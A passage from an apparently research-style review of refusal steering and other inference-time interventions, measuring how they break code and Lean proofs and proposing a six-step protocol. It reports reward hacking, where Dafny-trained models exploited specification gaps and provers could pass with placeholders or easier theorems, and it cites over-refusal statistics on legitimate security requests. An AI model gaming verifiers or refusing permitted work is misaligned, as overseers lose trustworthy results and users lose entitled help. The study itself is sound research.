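Kirtania and Iyer designed their vector to help the model find proofs, not to make it safer. Nobody appears to have published a test of a safety vector on formal proofs. The maths tests of refusal steering scored only final answers, so they can't show how often a refusal vector would make a prover choose the wrong lemma.

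### How retries hide a lower success rate

The fourth premise of the low-slack hypothesis is that nothing repairs the error. This premise is often false in practice, because many systems run the model in a loop. A compiler, schema validator or Lean reports an error, and the model uses the message to try again. *Goedel-Architect* (2026), for example, instructs its prover to work from the Lean compiler's feedback instead of silent reasoning.

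Suppose a model writes a correct program in 80% of attempts and steering lowers this to 50%. If the checker catches every error and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

where $p$ is the success rate per attempt. With up to five attempts, the unsteered model succeeds 99.97% of the time and the steered model 96.9%. An alignment tax of 30 points has shrunk to 3. The rest of the cost appears as extra computation, because the steered model needs an average of 1.94 attempts and the unsteered model only 1.25.

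Retries help much less when the failures are concentrated in certain tasks. Steering could also lower the success rate to 50% by leaving half the tasks unaffected and making the other half impossible. Five attempts would then be no better than one. Real provers also face tasks that more attempts rarely solve. Kim and Yun report that doubling the number of attempts from 32 to 64 raised DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL's score on miniF2F only from 48.0% to 48.8%.

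Severe damage is also hard to overcome by retrying. With the JSON vector that left Llama 3.1 8B with 1% accuracy, five independent attempts would have only about a 5% chance of producing at least one correct output. The software would presumably keep steering during retries, so the vector might also make the model worse at using the error message to correct its output.

How a system uses feedback can matter as much as the number of attempts. In Tan's pilot test of verified programming in Lean, a model's success rate was 46.2% when it repaired its proofs directly and 69.2% when software split each proof into smaller goals and used Lean's messages to guide revisions. On a larger benchmark, the second approach solved 7 of 42 tasks that the system had previously failed. These tests didn't involve steering, but they suggest that a good repair loop could hide a substantial drop in the success rate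 of each attempt.

Kirtania and Iyer's results already include some of this help, because their system checks each proof step, keeps only the valid ones and searches through many alternatives. They report that steering produced more failure cases along with the new proofs. The final score can therefore rise even if steering causes more errors per attempt.

### Errors that pass the check

Retries fix only errors that the checker reports. If the tests for `stale` never include an age exactly equal to the limit, a program that wrongly uses `>=` will pass and the loop will stop. The checker can also miss a call to the wrong tool if the arguments are valid. A missing bracket or an invented lemma triggers another attempt, but a wrong operator or tool name may reach the user. In a system with retries, the low-slack tokens that matter most are therefore those where a wrong choice still passes the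 checker.

Lean rejects invalid steps, but it doesn't check whether the theorem is the one the user meant. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found discrepancies between the formal and informal statements for more than half the problems in miniF2F. This matters most when the model has to translate the theorem as well as prove it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) describes a suitable test, which changes one symbol in a written proof, such as `>` to `≥`, and checks whether the model's Lean version keeps the change or silently undoes it. The test separately checks whether the Lean code compiles.

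A model can also exploit a weak specification. Tan trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks code against a formal specification. In an early experiment, the verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models were partly exploiting gaps in the specifications instead of writing the intended programs. To guard against similar shortcuts in Lean, *Goedel-Architect* forbids `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, and new axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. It also restores the original theorem statement before the final check, so the prover can't pass by proving something easier.

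Retries can increase the number of undetected errors. Suppose a steered model's JSON is correct in 50% of attempts, malformed in 30%, and valid but wrong in 20%. Without retries, 20% of requests end with a wrong answer that the validator accepts. If the software retries until the JSON is valid, 71% of requests (50/70) end correctly, but the undetected errors rise to 29%. If the JSON is a tool call that sends an email, a later check may find the mistake but can't unsend the email.

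## Intervening only on some prompts or some tokens

Retries repair damage after it happens. A developer can also try to prevent it by leaving harmless prompts or most tokens alone.

### Steering only the prompts that look harmful

Conditional steering uses a classifier to decide whether to add the refusal vector. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced CAST, which computes the cosine similarity between the prompt's activation and a second vector that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. CAST adds the refusal vector only if the similarity falls on the harmful side of a threshold. Otherwise, the model writes `stale` exactly as it would without steering.

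A threshold is least reliable on prompts unlike those the developer used to set it. In the original test of refusals, every harmless prompt came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. A boundary between harmful requests and everyday instructions could put a competition maths problem on either side. In the comparison by Sheng and colleagues, for example, CAST refused maths problems. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, used CAST's own search procedure to choose the layer and threshold for Llama 3.1 8B, and CAST again classified many maths problems as harmful.

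Their alternative measures whether the model is already likely to refuse. It computes the cosine similarity between the activation at the last prompt token and a refusal vector, averages this over all layers, and steers only if the average is positive. They build the vector using only harmful prompts, subtracting activations on prompts the model answered from activations on those it refused, so that the subject matter largely cancels out. This separated maths from harmful requests more reliably. But it may not help with false refusals. If the word "kill" already makes the model likely to refuse the request for `stale`, the average could be positive, and steering would make the refusal more certain.

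### A map that sends harmless prompts to zero

AlphaSteer has no threshold. It multiplies the activation by a matrix $\Delta$ and adds the result:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h$$

Sheng and colleagues choose $\Delta$ so that $\Delta h$ is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector for harmful ones. Suppose activations have only two entries, every harmless prompt in the training data has the form $(x, 0)$, a typical harmful prompt is $(1, 2)$ and the refusal vector is $(-2, 2)$. This matrix does the job:

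$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

$\Delta$ sends $(3, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$ to $(-2, 2)$. In this example, activations from harmless prompts have no component along the second axis, so that axis is the null space. The output of $\Delta$ depends only on the part of an activation that lies in the null space.

Real activations use nearly every direction a little, so the null space is an approximation. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries, Sheng and colleagues collected about 14,000 harmless prompts and treated the 60% of directions those prompts used least as unused.

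Where $\Delta h$ is zero, raising the strength $\lambda$ has no effect. AlphaSteer's maths scores stayed largely level as the strength rose, while the other steering methods tended to lose ability. A high strength is sometimes necessary. For one attack that flips the characters in a request, AlphaSteer stopped only 2% of attempts at a strength of 0.4, but 99% at 0.5.

### A proof, an audit and an exploit test

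A formal proof might not resemble any of the harmless training prompts. In the two-dimensional example, its activation could be $(3, 0.2)$, and $\Delta$ would add a tenth of the refusal vector.

Some evidence suggests that this leak can be small. When Sheng and colleagues removed all the maths from the harmless data, no maths score changed by more than 4 points on any of three models. The remaining prompts still covered 92% of the squared length of the maths activations, down from 97%. The uncovered part has 8% of the squared length but 28% of the length, so the matrix can still act on it.

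Poorer coverage lowered Llama's maths scores. With 3,000 harmless prompts instead of 14,000, its MATH score fell from 46% to 37% and its GSM8K score from 84% to 78%. Treating 99% of directions as unused instead of 60% lowered the scores to 23% on MATH and 33% on GSM8K. The model still answered 78% of the XSTest questions in that setting, so refusals may not account for the whole drop. None of the three sources of harmless prompts specialises in formal proofs. A developer who wants to steer a Lean prover could first measure coverage on Lean prompts, which requires only the activations from those prompts.

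Security work is harder, because harmless requests can closely resemble harmful ones. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from a student competition in defending computer networks. Unsteered models from 2024 refused 30.5% of the requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. Saying that the work was authorised made refusals more common. The text's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, predicted refusals much better than the suspicious words did (AUROC 0.827 against 0.572). Activations also represent meaning, so a steering gate could easily make the same mistakes.

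Some requests can't be classified correctly from the prompt alone. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private Python codebase for common vulnerabilities, which could be an audit or the start of a break-in. A gate that reads only the prompt has to treat an auditor and an attacker alike, because identical prompts produce identical activations.

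Suppose a code reviewer asks for a test that tries to exploit a file-upload function by requesting `../../etc/passwd`. CAST would either not steer the model or apply the full vector, probably causing a refusal. AlphaSteer could apply only part of the vector. If the activation is $(2, 1)$, it adds half the refusal vector, which might not be enough to make the model refuse. The model might write a test that requests `photo.png`, which passes but doesn't check for the flaw. Partial steering is therefore a greater risk to correctness than a refusal, because the reviewer would notice a refusal.

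Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tested such near misses directly. For each of 50 successful jailbreaks per model, they generated harmful variants and ten harmless neighbours. Five neighbours kept the structure of the harmful request and five reused its key words. Each cell gives the result for Llama 3.1 8B and then Gemma 3 4B:

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered | MMLU |
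|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.2% / 18.2% | 97.1% / 98.8% | 68.3% / 58.4% |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 88.4% / 87.1% | 47.8% / 28.4% | 62.1% / 41.2% |
| CAST | 81.5% / 58.5% | 70.8% / 76.8% | 68.2% / 57.9% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% / 65.8% | 73.8% / 94.8% | 65.8% / 48.2% |

CAST barely changed MMLU scores but made the models refuse many harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. With AlphaSteer, Gemma answered nearly all of these prompts but lost 10 points on MMLU, and Mistral 7B also lost 10 points. These results would make sense if a threshold steers a few prompts at full strength while a continuous map steers many prompts weakly, but Canesse and colleagues didn't test that explanation. AlphaSteer's record on maths therefore doesn't guarantee that it preserves other abilities on other models. These tests didn't involve running any code.

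Steering in the opposite direction can correct some false refusals, but it can also make the model less safe on jailbreak prompts. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered models to answer harmless questions that look dangerous, while training the vectors to preserve refusals of harmful ones. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, all five methods raised GSM8K accuracy by 2 to 6 points, but the safety score on jailbreak prompts fell from 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.36.

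A prompt gate can stop an intervention from degrading ordinary code, but it doesn't show which parts of the code were affected. When the gate leaves a prompt alone, the brackets, the operators and the model's interpretation of the request are all unaffected. If the gate fails and the model refuses, the prompt was misclassified. Only programs that the model completes under a full or partial intervention can show which tokens are easily disrupted.

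### Steering only the uncertain tokens

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, select tokens instead of prompts. Their method, Sparse Inference-time Alignment (SIA), uses a value model, a second network that estimates how good the finished answer will be given the text so far. The software runs it on each of the ten most probable next tokens and reweights them:

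$$p_i' \propto p_i\, e^{\beta V_i} \quad \text{if } H > \tau, \qquad p_i' = p_i \quad \text{otherwise}$$

The intervention adds $\beta V_i$ to the logit of token $i$ only where the entropy $H$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$. In the main experiments $\beta$ is 1, so if one token's value is 2 higher than another's, its logit increases by 2 more.

They compared entropy with other ways of choosing the tokens, using Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B on 100 harmful and 100 ordinary requests:

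- Random selection did worse than entropy throughout, so the benefit didn't come just from steering less.
- Steering only the first tokens of the answer worked fairly well on harmful requests when the share of steered tokens was small, but it soon stopped improving and did badly on ordinary requests.
- An attention gate steered where the previous token had drawn on text further back. Its gains were less consistent.
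- The entropy gate gave the best results at nearly every share of steered tokens.

In larger tests on Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, scores usually peaked when SIA steered between 20% and 80% of tokens. Steering more tokens did not raise scores further and sometimes made answers worse. With GPT-4o as the judge, Qwen3-4B's average score on ordinary requests was 7.17 out of 10 without steering, 7.18 with every token steered and 7.69 with SIA. On harmful requests, the model scored 9.34 with SIA, slightly below its 9.56 with every token steered.

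Hu and colleagues didn't test whether code or maths remained correct. Their benchmarks cover harmful requests, general instructions and common misconceptions. The general instructions include some coding and maths, but a reward model or GPT-4o graded the answers, which were limited to 256 tokens.

The 20–80% range probably doesn't carry over to formal work either. The best entropy threshold was usually around 1.0. In the maths solutions by Qwen3-8B described earlier, only a fifth of tokens had an entropy above 0.672, so a threshold of 1.0 would steer less than a fifth of them.

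### Where an entropy gate sends the push

An entropy gate skips closing brackets and other tokens that the model predicts with high confidence. This matters most under sampling, where small changes to many confident predictions add up. Hu and colleagues found that steering too many tokens made the model's predictions more uncertain again, which they attribute to noise from the value model overriding confident predictions.

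A threshold of 1.0, like SWEET's, exempts any choice between two tokens, such as `<` and `<=`. The gate therefore applies the bias only where at least three tokens are plausible, and in some of those places only one token is correct. For example, if the model gives five lemma endings 20% each after `Nat.add_` and only one is right, the entropy is 1.61, so the gate allows the bias. Adding a bias of 2 to one wrong ending raises its probability to 65% and lowers the right ending's to 9%.

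An experiment from outside safety research shows how damaging changes at uncertain tokens can be. Guan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention with Entropy-Triggered KV Refresh*, studied sparse attention, which saves time by letting the model read only part of the preceding text's stored activations. As Qwen3-8B worked through 500 competition maths problems, they used predictions from sparse attention only at steps with an entropy of at least 0.5, about 15% of the total. They discarded the altered activations after each of these steps, so the change could affect the rest of the answer only through the token it had produced.

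Disturbing steps where the model was uncertain lowered accuracy from 82.5% to 71.7%, while disturbing the same number of steps at random positions lowered it only to 81.1%. Part of the loss came from unfinished answers, since the share that hit the token limit rose from 8.1% to 22.5%. The shortcut also distorts predictions more when the model is uncertain, so the experiment doesn't show that an equally large disturbance would do more harm at those steps.

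Changing uncertain tokens can also help. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced a base model's token with a better-trained model's choice wherever the entropy exceeded a threshold. This affected 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens, and in one pair of 7-billion-parameter models it was enough to match the better model. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) likewise reports that base and reasoning models disagree on few tokens, mostly where the base model is uncertain. The effect of an intervention therefore depends heavily on which tokens it favors, and a value model trained to reward safe, helpful prose may be unable to distinguish a correct lemma from a wrong one.

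Token gating is also limited for activation steering because switching off the vector at one token leaves earlier activations changed. Guan and colleagues measured a similar effect with a shortcut that replaced full attention. When they restored full attention at the uncertain steps but kept the stored activations that the shortcut had distorted, they recovered only 2.8 of the 10.8 lost points.

If an entropy gate restored a program's pass rate, and a random gate that steered equally many tokens didn't, most of the drop must have come from steering tokens below the entropy threshold. These include brackets the model is nearly certain of and tokens where it is split between two operators. If the entropy gate failed with a logit bias, the likely cause would be steering uncertain tokens that have few substitutes. With a steering vector, failure could also mean that the stored activations were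 already damaged.

### What a slack gate would need to know

A gate based on slack would let the intervention act only at high-slack tokens. It would also need to identify which alternatives work there. After `return [`, the names `a` and `age` both work, but `)` doesn't, so the intervention should move probability only between the tokens that work. If their pass rates differ by at most 0.1, intervening at that position can lower the pass rate by at most 10 percentage points, however strong the intervention is.

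Measuring this while the model writes is impractical. By the earlier estimate, a 200-token program needs 400,000 test completions. These average 100 tokens each, so the model would have to generate 40 million tokens to write one program. The tests would also have to exist before the program does, and software that had all these pass rates could choose the best token every time.

A value model that predicts whether the tests will pass would take less compute, but a slack gate would have to run it at every token to decide where to intervene. With ten candidates and a value model as large as the main one, this would take roughly ten times the compute of ordinary generation. SIA runs its value model only at uncertain tokens, which it finds with almost no extra compute.

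A parser takes far less compute. It could switch the intervention off at operators, numbers, brackets and names already in use, and leave it on in comments and at new names. The watermark that left names, dates and numbers unbiased worked similarly and avoided most of the factual errors. Even with a parser, a steered comment could still cause errors in the model's next line.

A slack gate would carry out the test proposed earlier by suspending an intervention only at low-slack tokens. Comparing it with a gate that suspends the intervention at the same number of randomly chosen tokens would show whether any recovery came just from intervening less. If the slack gate failed even with accurate estimates of slack, the cause could be stored activations or the accumulated effect of many individually harmless changes.

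Even a perfect slack gate would not suit some safety rules. For example, when only `process.kill()` passes the test, the slack at that token is 1, so the gate would switch off a rule against `kill` where the rule is meant to apply.

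## How to measure where the cost falls

Measuring slack at every token takes too much compute for a deployed system, but researchers can measure it at selected tokens in a few hundred problems. That could be enough to find where an intervention breaks code or proofs, provided the benchmark can detect the damage.

### Why a one-letter answer hides the damage

Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, first chose MMLU to measure how much steering impaired their models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters. They added the steering vector only at the last token position, and accuracy stayed flat at every steering strength. When they steered every position as a check, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%.

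Steering at the last position acts once when the model answers an MMLU question with a single letter, but 200 times when it writes a 200-token program. If each steered token has a 0.3% chance of a mistake that ruins the answer, accuracy on one-letter answers falls by 0.3 points, which is too small to notice, but 45% of the programs fail. Bhandari and Wade therefore switched to GSM8K, where the model writes out its working.

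In that check, the model chose its letter at a steered position in both conditions, so most of the 44-point drop must have come from steering the earlier text. This supports the diffuse account, in which steering degrades the whole computation, but it is only one check, and the study didn't involve safety vectors.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found a similar gap between short and long answers. Raj chose steering strengths that kept the estimated loss on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests within 3 points. At those strengths, GSM8K accuracy still fell by an average of 10.2 points across four models. Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, had warned that many steering studies ignored lost ability or measured it in ways that underestimated it.

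Longer answers create a different problem because a script has to find the result in the text. Bhandari and Wade's script missed some correct answers that ended in a bare number. Fixing it changed 1,644 scores, all from wrong to right. The scoring errors alone had made one Llama run look so damaged that their rules excluded it.

### Comparing costs at equal effect

Two interventions at the same strength $\alpha$ may differ greatly in how much they change behaviour. The weaker one will usually look safer for code simply because it does less. Bhandari and Wade instead compare costs at the strength $\alpha^*$ where the behaviour has changed by a set fraction, usually half, of its largest measured change:

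$$\text{cost} = \text{cap}(0) - \text{cap}(\alpha^*)$$

Here $\text{cap}(\alpha)$ is accuracy at strength $\alpha$. By this measure, sentiment steering lowered the uncompressed models' GSM8K accuracy by 2 to 5 points. For refusal steering, a researcher could find the strength at which each method stops 90% of jailbreaks, then compare pass@1 on ordinary programming tasks at those strengths.

The method fails if a collapsed output counts as a strong effect. When Bhandari and Wade steered models toward longer reasoning, high strengths eventually stopped every answer from ending properly, and they recorded such answers as having zero length. For three of four models, their formula counted this as the largest change in behaviour, so it placed $\alpha^*$ where outputs began to collapse. The measured drop in performance averaged 53 points where at least 30% of answers failed to end properly, but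 8 points where fewer than 5% did. They solved this by choosing $\alpha^*$ only from strengths with a failure rate of at most 10%. Refusal steering needs a similar rule, because a model that writes gibberish would also be scored as resisting every jailbreak.

Each version of a model also needs its own unsteered baseline. Compressing Mistral 7B's weights to 4 bits lowered its GSM8K score from 54.5% to 36.5% before any steering. Comparing the steered, compressed model with the original would wrongly count that 18-point drop as an effect of steering.

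### Step 1: score verified solutions token by token

Start with programs that the unmodified model wrote and that passed every test. Feed each program back to the model twice, with and without the intervention, and record how much the intervention lowers the log-probability of each token:

$$d_t = \ln p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \ln p'(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

$y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $p'$ is the probability with the intervention. Both runs use the same text, so an earlier change of wording can't affect $d_t$. The values of $d_t$ add up to the drop in the log-probability of that exact program.

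A large $d_t$ isn't necessarily harmful. If steering lowers the probability of `a` as the loop variable in `stale` from 60% to 20%, and `age` gains the difference, $d_t$ is 1.10 but the pass rate doesn't change. If steering lowers the probability of `>` from 72% to 50%, and `>=` gains the difference, $d_t$ is only 0.36, but with the pass rates assumed earlier, this change lowers the overall pass rate by 21 points.

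*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compares a 32-billion-parameter base model with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using a related measure of how far two distributions differ. The base and trained models' predictions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions for one training method and more than 98% for another. Function words and reasoning terms were common where the predictions differed, while numerals and operators were common where they agreed. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) reports a similar pattern when the prompt changes. Large shifts occur mostly at words like "But" and "Wait", and predictions for digits and operators barely change.

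If safety vectors act the same way, they won't affect most operators. Nobody appears to have published these scores for a safety vector on verified code.

### Step 2: force alternatives and run completions

Telling a harmless change of name from a harmful change of operator requires completions. *CreditFilter* (2026) makes a similar distinction for training, where the model's own probabilities show how likely it is to take another path, but estimating the consequences of doing so requires continuations.

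Testing 20 positions instead of all 200 cuts the earlier estimate of 400,000 completions per program to 40,000. The 20 could be ten where the intervention moves the most probability and ten chosen at random to check what the first ten miss. To estimate the total loss, the researcher should sample positions from answers the modified model wrote, because the losses at those positions add up to the alignment tax.

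Entropy is a poor way to choose which positions to sample from, as it was in the earlier maths experiments. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) describes an experiment in which 16 completions were sampled from each of 128 line breaks in a long maths solution. Six of the ten positions chosen by entropy came after the point where every completion was already correct.

The later steps also need slack labels for programs that don't exist yet, since a modified model won't write the verified solution word for word. A small classifier trained on the measured tokens could supply them. A parser would take less compute but be less accurate. For example, the code watermark in *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (2026) puts a weaker bias on keywords, operators and brackets than on names and literal values, but a literal such as the `10` in a formula may have no substitute.

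### Step 3: intervene only at chosen positions

The next step is to run the intervention in three versions: only at low-slack tokens, only at high-slack tokens, and only at random tokens. Each version should change the same number of tokens, at similar places in the program, because an early change can affect everything after it.

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison on prose in *Right Token, Right Time*. They varied only which tokens they steered, keeping the vector, strength and target share of steered tokens the same. Their random version follows *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which steers each token independently with a fixed probability.

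The choice of which tokens to steer strongly affected fluency. When Eshraghi and colleagues steered half of Gemma 2 2B's tokens to reduce toxicity, perplexity rose from 23.0 to 30.2 with random tokens, to 28.1 with high-entropy tokens, and to only 24.5 with the tokens whose activations were furthest from the desired behaviour. When they steered few tokens, choosing those furthest from the desired behaviour also changed toxicity and emotion two to three times as much as choosing at random. They measured fluency and had language models judge the answers, but they didn't run any code.

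Making the pushes equal in size is harder. A logit bias of 2 against the right token moves the distribution about a hundred times as far, measured by KL divergence, when that token starts at 60% as when it starts at 99.9%. Using the same bias everywhere shows what a deployed intervention would do. Fixing the KL divergence instead shows which tokens are more fragile under an equal disturbance, but it requires a much stronger bias at confident tokens. Both versions are worth running because low-slack tokens are often confident ones.

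*SynMark* (2026) includes a partial test on code. Its watermark weakens the bias towards favoured tokens where syntax matters, and it also selects those tokens differently. Pass@1 was 37.0% with both changes and 25.6% with a fixed bias and the older selection method. Either change could be responsible for the gain.

### Step 4: switch the intervention off and see what returns

The reverse experiment applies the intervention at every position except chosen ones. There are two ways to suspend steering at a chosen token. The first omits the steering vector at that token but keeps the stored activations from earlier steered tokens. The second runs an unsteered copy of the model on the same text and takes that token from its output. If only the second method restores the pass rate, the stored activations are causing the damage.

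The Qwen Pilot Team used the second method to compare a base model with a trained one. As the base model solved competition problems from AIME 2024, they let the trained model choose the next token wherever the two disagreed strongly. Replacing 3.9% of tokens this way raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's level. Replacing 5% of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices lowered its accuracy to about 8%.

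Most of the base model's replacements looked reasonable, and some seemed interchangeable with the originals. A person judging the slack by reading the text would therefore have overestimated it, which is a good reason to measure it with completions instead.

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered either the last prompt token alone or five tokens starting there, then let the model continue unsteered. On four models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, this often kept much of the intended effect, including refusal of harmful requests, and preserved more accuracy on MMLU-Pro and MATH-500 than steering throughout. Brief steering also changed how a model formatted its final answer after a long stretch of reasoning.

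If this holds for code, a developer could protect most of a program without measuring slack. But the result doesn't show which later tokens were fragile, because Zhu and Zhu stopped intervening on all of them at once. They also chose the intervention strength separately for each duration.

Tests should measure the effect of steering prompt tokens separately from the effect of steering output tokens. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists the highest strengths it used before text became corrupted. The limit was 5 when steering all prompt tokens, but 50 for Gemma and 80 for Llama when steering all output tokens. Turning steering off in the prompt might therefore restore more correctness than turning it off at every operator.

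### A ratio for how concentrated the damage is

The results of step 4 can be summarised by a concentration ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{share of lost correctness restored}}{\text{share of tokens spared}}$$

In an invented example, steering lowers pass@1 from 80% to 68%, a loss of 12 points. Leaving the 10% of tokens with the least slack unsteered brings it back to 76%, restoring 8 of the 12 points. The ratio is (8/12)/0.10, or 6.7. It can't exceed 10 here unless pass@1 rises above the original 80%. If leaving a random 10% unsteered restores only 1 point, the ratio for random tokens is 0.8.

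The comparison with random tokens is necessary because evenly spread damage doesn't always give a ratio of 1. Suppose steering causes an average of two independent fatal errors per program, spread evenly over the tokens. About 86% of the programs that would have worked now fail. Sparing a random tenth of the tokens rescues only about 3.5% of these failed programs, a ratio of 0.35, because most of the others still contain an error elsewhere. Low-slack tokens matter disproportionately if their ratio is well above the ratio for random tokens.

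Exempting some tokens from the intervention can also weaken its safety effect. If the model then refuses fewer harmful requests, a fair comparison requires raising the intervention's strength until the refusal rate returns to what it was before the exemption.

### Step 5: compare random vectors

Adding a random vector of the same length tests whether disturbing the activations is harmful regardless of direction. The test is lenient because, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any given direction is typically about 1/64, so a random vector barely changes the activations along the direction that separates `>` from `>=`.

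In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) replayed 960 interventions on Qwen3-14B and found this problem, with random vectors nearly perpendicular to the real one. Another common control reverses a random selection of the original example pairs before averaging them all. Those vectors had the opposite problem, often still pointing largely in the intended direction.

Raj used both controls and added a third, in which random vectors were scaled until they disturbed predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector did. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 points, while all three controls had almost no effect. Raj used the controls to study behaviour, not accuracy. The third control would be the most useful for code, because it would separate the effect of a refusal vector's content from the effect of a general disturbance.

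So far, random vectors have done little harm to formal work. Yan and Yao report no notable effect in their secure-coding experiments. In *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026), random vectors changed the GSM8K scores of two models by at most 0.1 points. But they lowered the score of one of those models on another benchmark, SQA, from 65.6% to 58.4%, so a single test isn't enough to show that a disturbance is harmless.

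Random controls are also useful in tests that try to restore correctness. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) examines 72 cases in which a perturbation had made a model fail. Moving the activation halfway back to its value in the unperturbed run restored correctness in 51.4% of them, compared with 2.8% for random changes of the same size.

### Step 6: sort the failures

The last step is to sort the failures into refusals, unfinished outputs, malformed outputs and valid but wrong ones. For malformed outputs, the parser's error message gives more detail. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) sorted 53,888 outputs from each of several models this way. One trained model wrote an unmatched closing bracket in 28,115 of its outputs, as in `range(1, len(numbers))):`. Only 216 of the base model's outputs failed to parse, for many different reasons. Training caused the bracket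 errors, but an intervention that damaged one kind of token would leave a similar pattern.

Lean reports the first tactic that fails in a proof, and Kim and Yun use this signal in training. The cause may be an earlier tactic, since a valid tactic can lead to a goal that the model can't prove.

Some local damage would be easy to miss in prose but would make a parser fail. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) describes steered outputs with a nonsensical symbol at the steered position and mostly coherent text after it.

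### What each account predicts

The low-slack account blames individual token choices, the diffuse account blames a general loss of ability, and the artefact account blames the measurement. They make different predictions at most steps:

| Step | Low-slack | Diffuse | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Score solutions | A few operators, names and brackets lose probability | Most tokens lose some probability | Tokens inside the program barely change |
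| 2. Force alternatives | Most of the cost is at tokens with few substitutes | Much of the cost may also be there, because a confused model makes its errors visible at those tokens | The cost is at tokens that set the layout, such as an opening sentence |
| 3. Intervene selectively | Low-slack positions do far more damage than random ones | All three choices do similar damage | Only changes to the layout do damage |
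| 4. Switch off | Sparing low-slack tokens restores most of the loss | Little returns until the prompt is also unsteered | A better script restores most of the loss |
| 5. Random vectors | Little loss, because they rarely shift the important margins | Similar loss if any disturbance is harmful, little if the vector's content is to blame | Little loss unless the layout changes |
| 6. Sort failures | Isolated wrong operators, names or brackets | Many kinds, including misunderstood tasks and endless output | Correct programs marked wrong |

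Step 4 separates the low-slack and diffuse accounts best.

### How many problems the experiment needs

The same problems should go to the model with and without the intervention, because only the answers that change are informative. If a share $b$ of answers breaks and a share $c$ is mended, the number of problems needed is approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{b+c} + 0.84\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2}\right)^2}{(b-c)^2}$$

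If an intervention breaks 10% of answers and fixes 5%, the net loss is 5 percentage points. An experiment needs about 470 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting that loss at the usual 0.05 significance threshold. HumanEval has 164 problems, which gives only about a 38% chance. Adding the 500 test problems in MBPP would be enough.

The number of problems needed depends heavily on how many answers the intervention mends. If it broke 5% of answers and mended none, the net loss would be the same, but about 155 problems would be enough to detect it. If the two versions of the model answered different problems and passed 75% and 70% of them, each version would need about 1,250 problems.

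*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports results for a method that interrupts a model when its code breaks a security rule. On one benchmark, the method changed 6.5% of Qwen2.5-72B's cases from failure to success and 16.9% from success to failure. For DeepSeek-flash, the figures were 25.0% and 5.5%. Qwen's net loss was 10.4 percentage points, but the outcome changed in 23.4% of its cases. Detecting that loss would take about 170 problems if they were independent.

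Raj's GSM8K test used only 64 questions. The average loss was 10 points, but a loss was clear from the confidence interval in only 14 of 56 conditions. The results in the other 42 don't show that steering was harmless. Step 4 compares two partial recoveries, so it needs more problems than detecting the original loss does.

The experimenter should also choose the strength on one set of problems and test it on another. When Raj allowed a loss of at most 1 point on the multiple-choice tests, 24 settings qualified, but only 9 of them met that limit on new questions and still changed the behaviour.

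### Predicting side effects before steering

Steps 2 to 4 would take less work if researchers could predict which tokens a vector will change. The first-order formula gives a simple estimate of how a vector changes each margin, so researchers can first test the tokens whose margins are predicted to fall below zero.

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) used statistics from the unsteered model to forecast the effects of steering 300 sparse-autoencoder features in each of four models. These statistics included how close a feature's direction is to those of other features and which logits it affects directly. They predicted how consistent a feature's effect would be and how much it would disturb other features, though less well in Gemma 2 2B. The most useful statistic differed between models. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) likewise suggests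 flagging features with many close neighbours before steering them.

Side effects are harder to forecast for whole behaviours. Ong and colleagues found that the size of a side effect depends mostly on which behaviour changes, while its direction depends on how that behaviour interacts with the steered one. In Raj's 1,176 measurements, the angle between two behaviours' vectors weakly predicted whether steering one would raise or lower the other (a correlation of 0.29), but not by how much (0.04). None of this work predicts whether a program will pass its tests, so forecasts can help narrow the search, but completions still have to be generated and tested.

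### Confounds

Most tasks have several correct solutions. If the verified program uses a list comprehension and steering makes the model prefer a loop, the model will give the verified program a much lower probability in step 1, even if its own program is just as good. Scoring several different verified solutions for each task reduces this problem, and so does checking every apparent loss against the pass rate.

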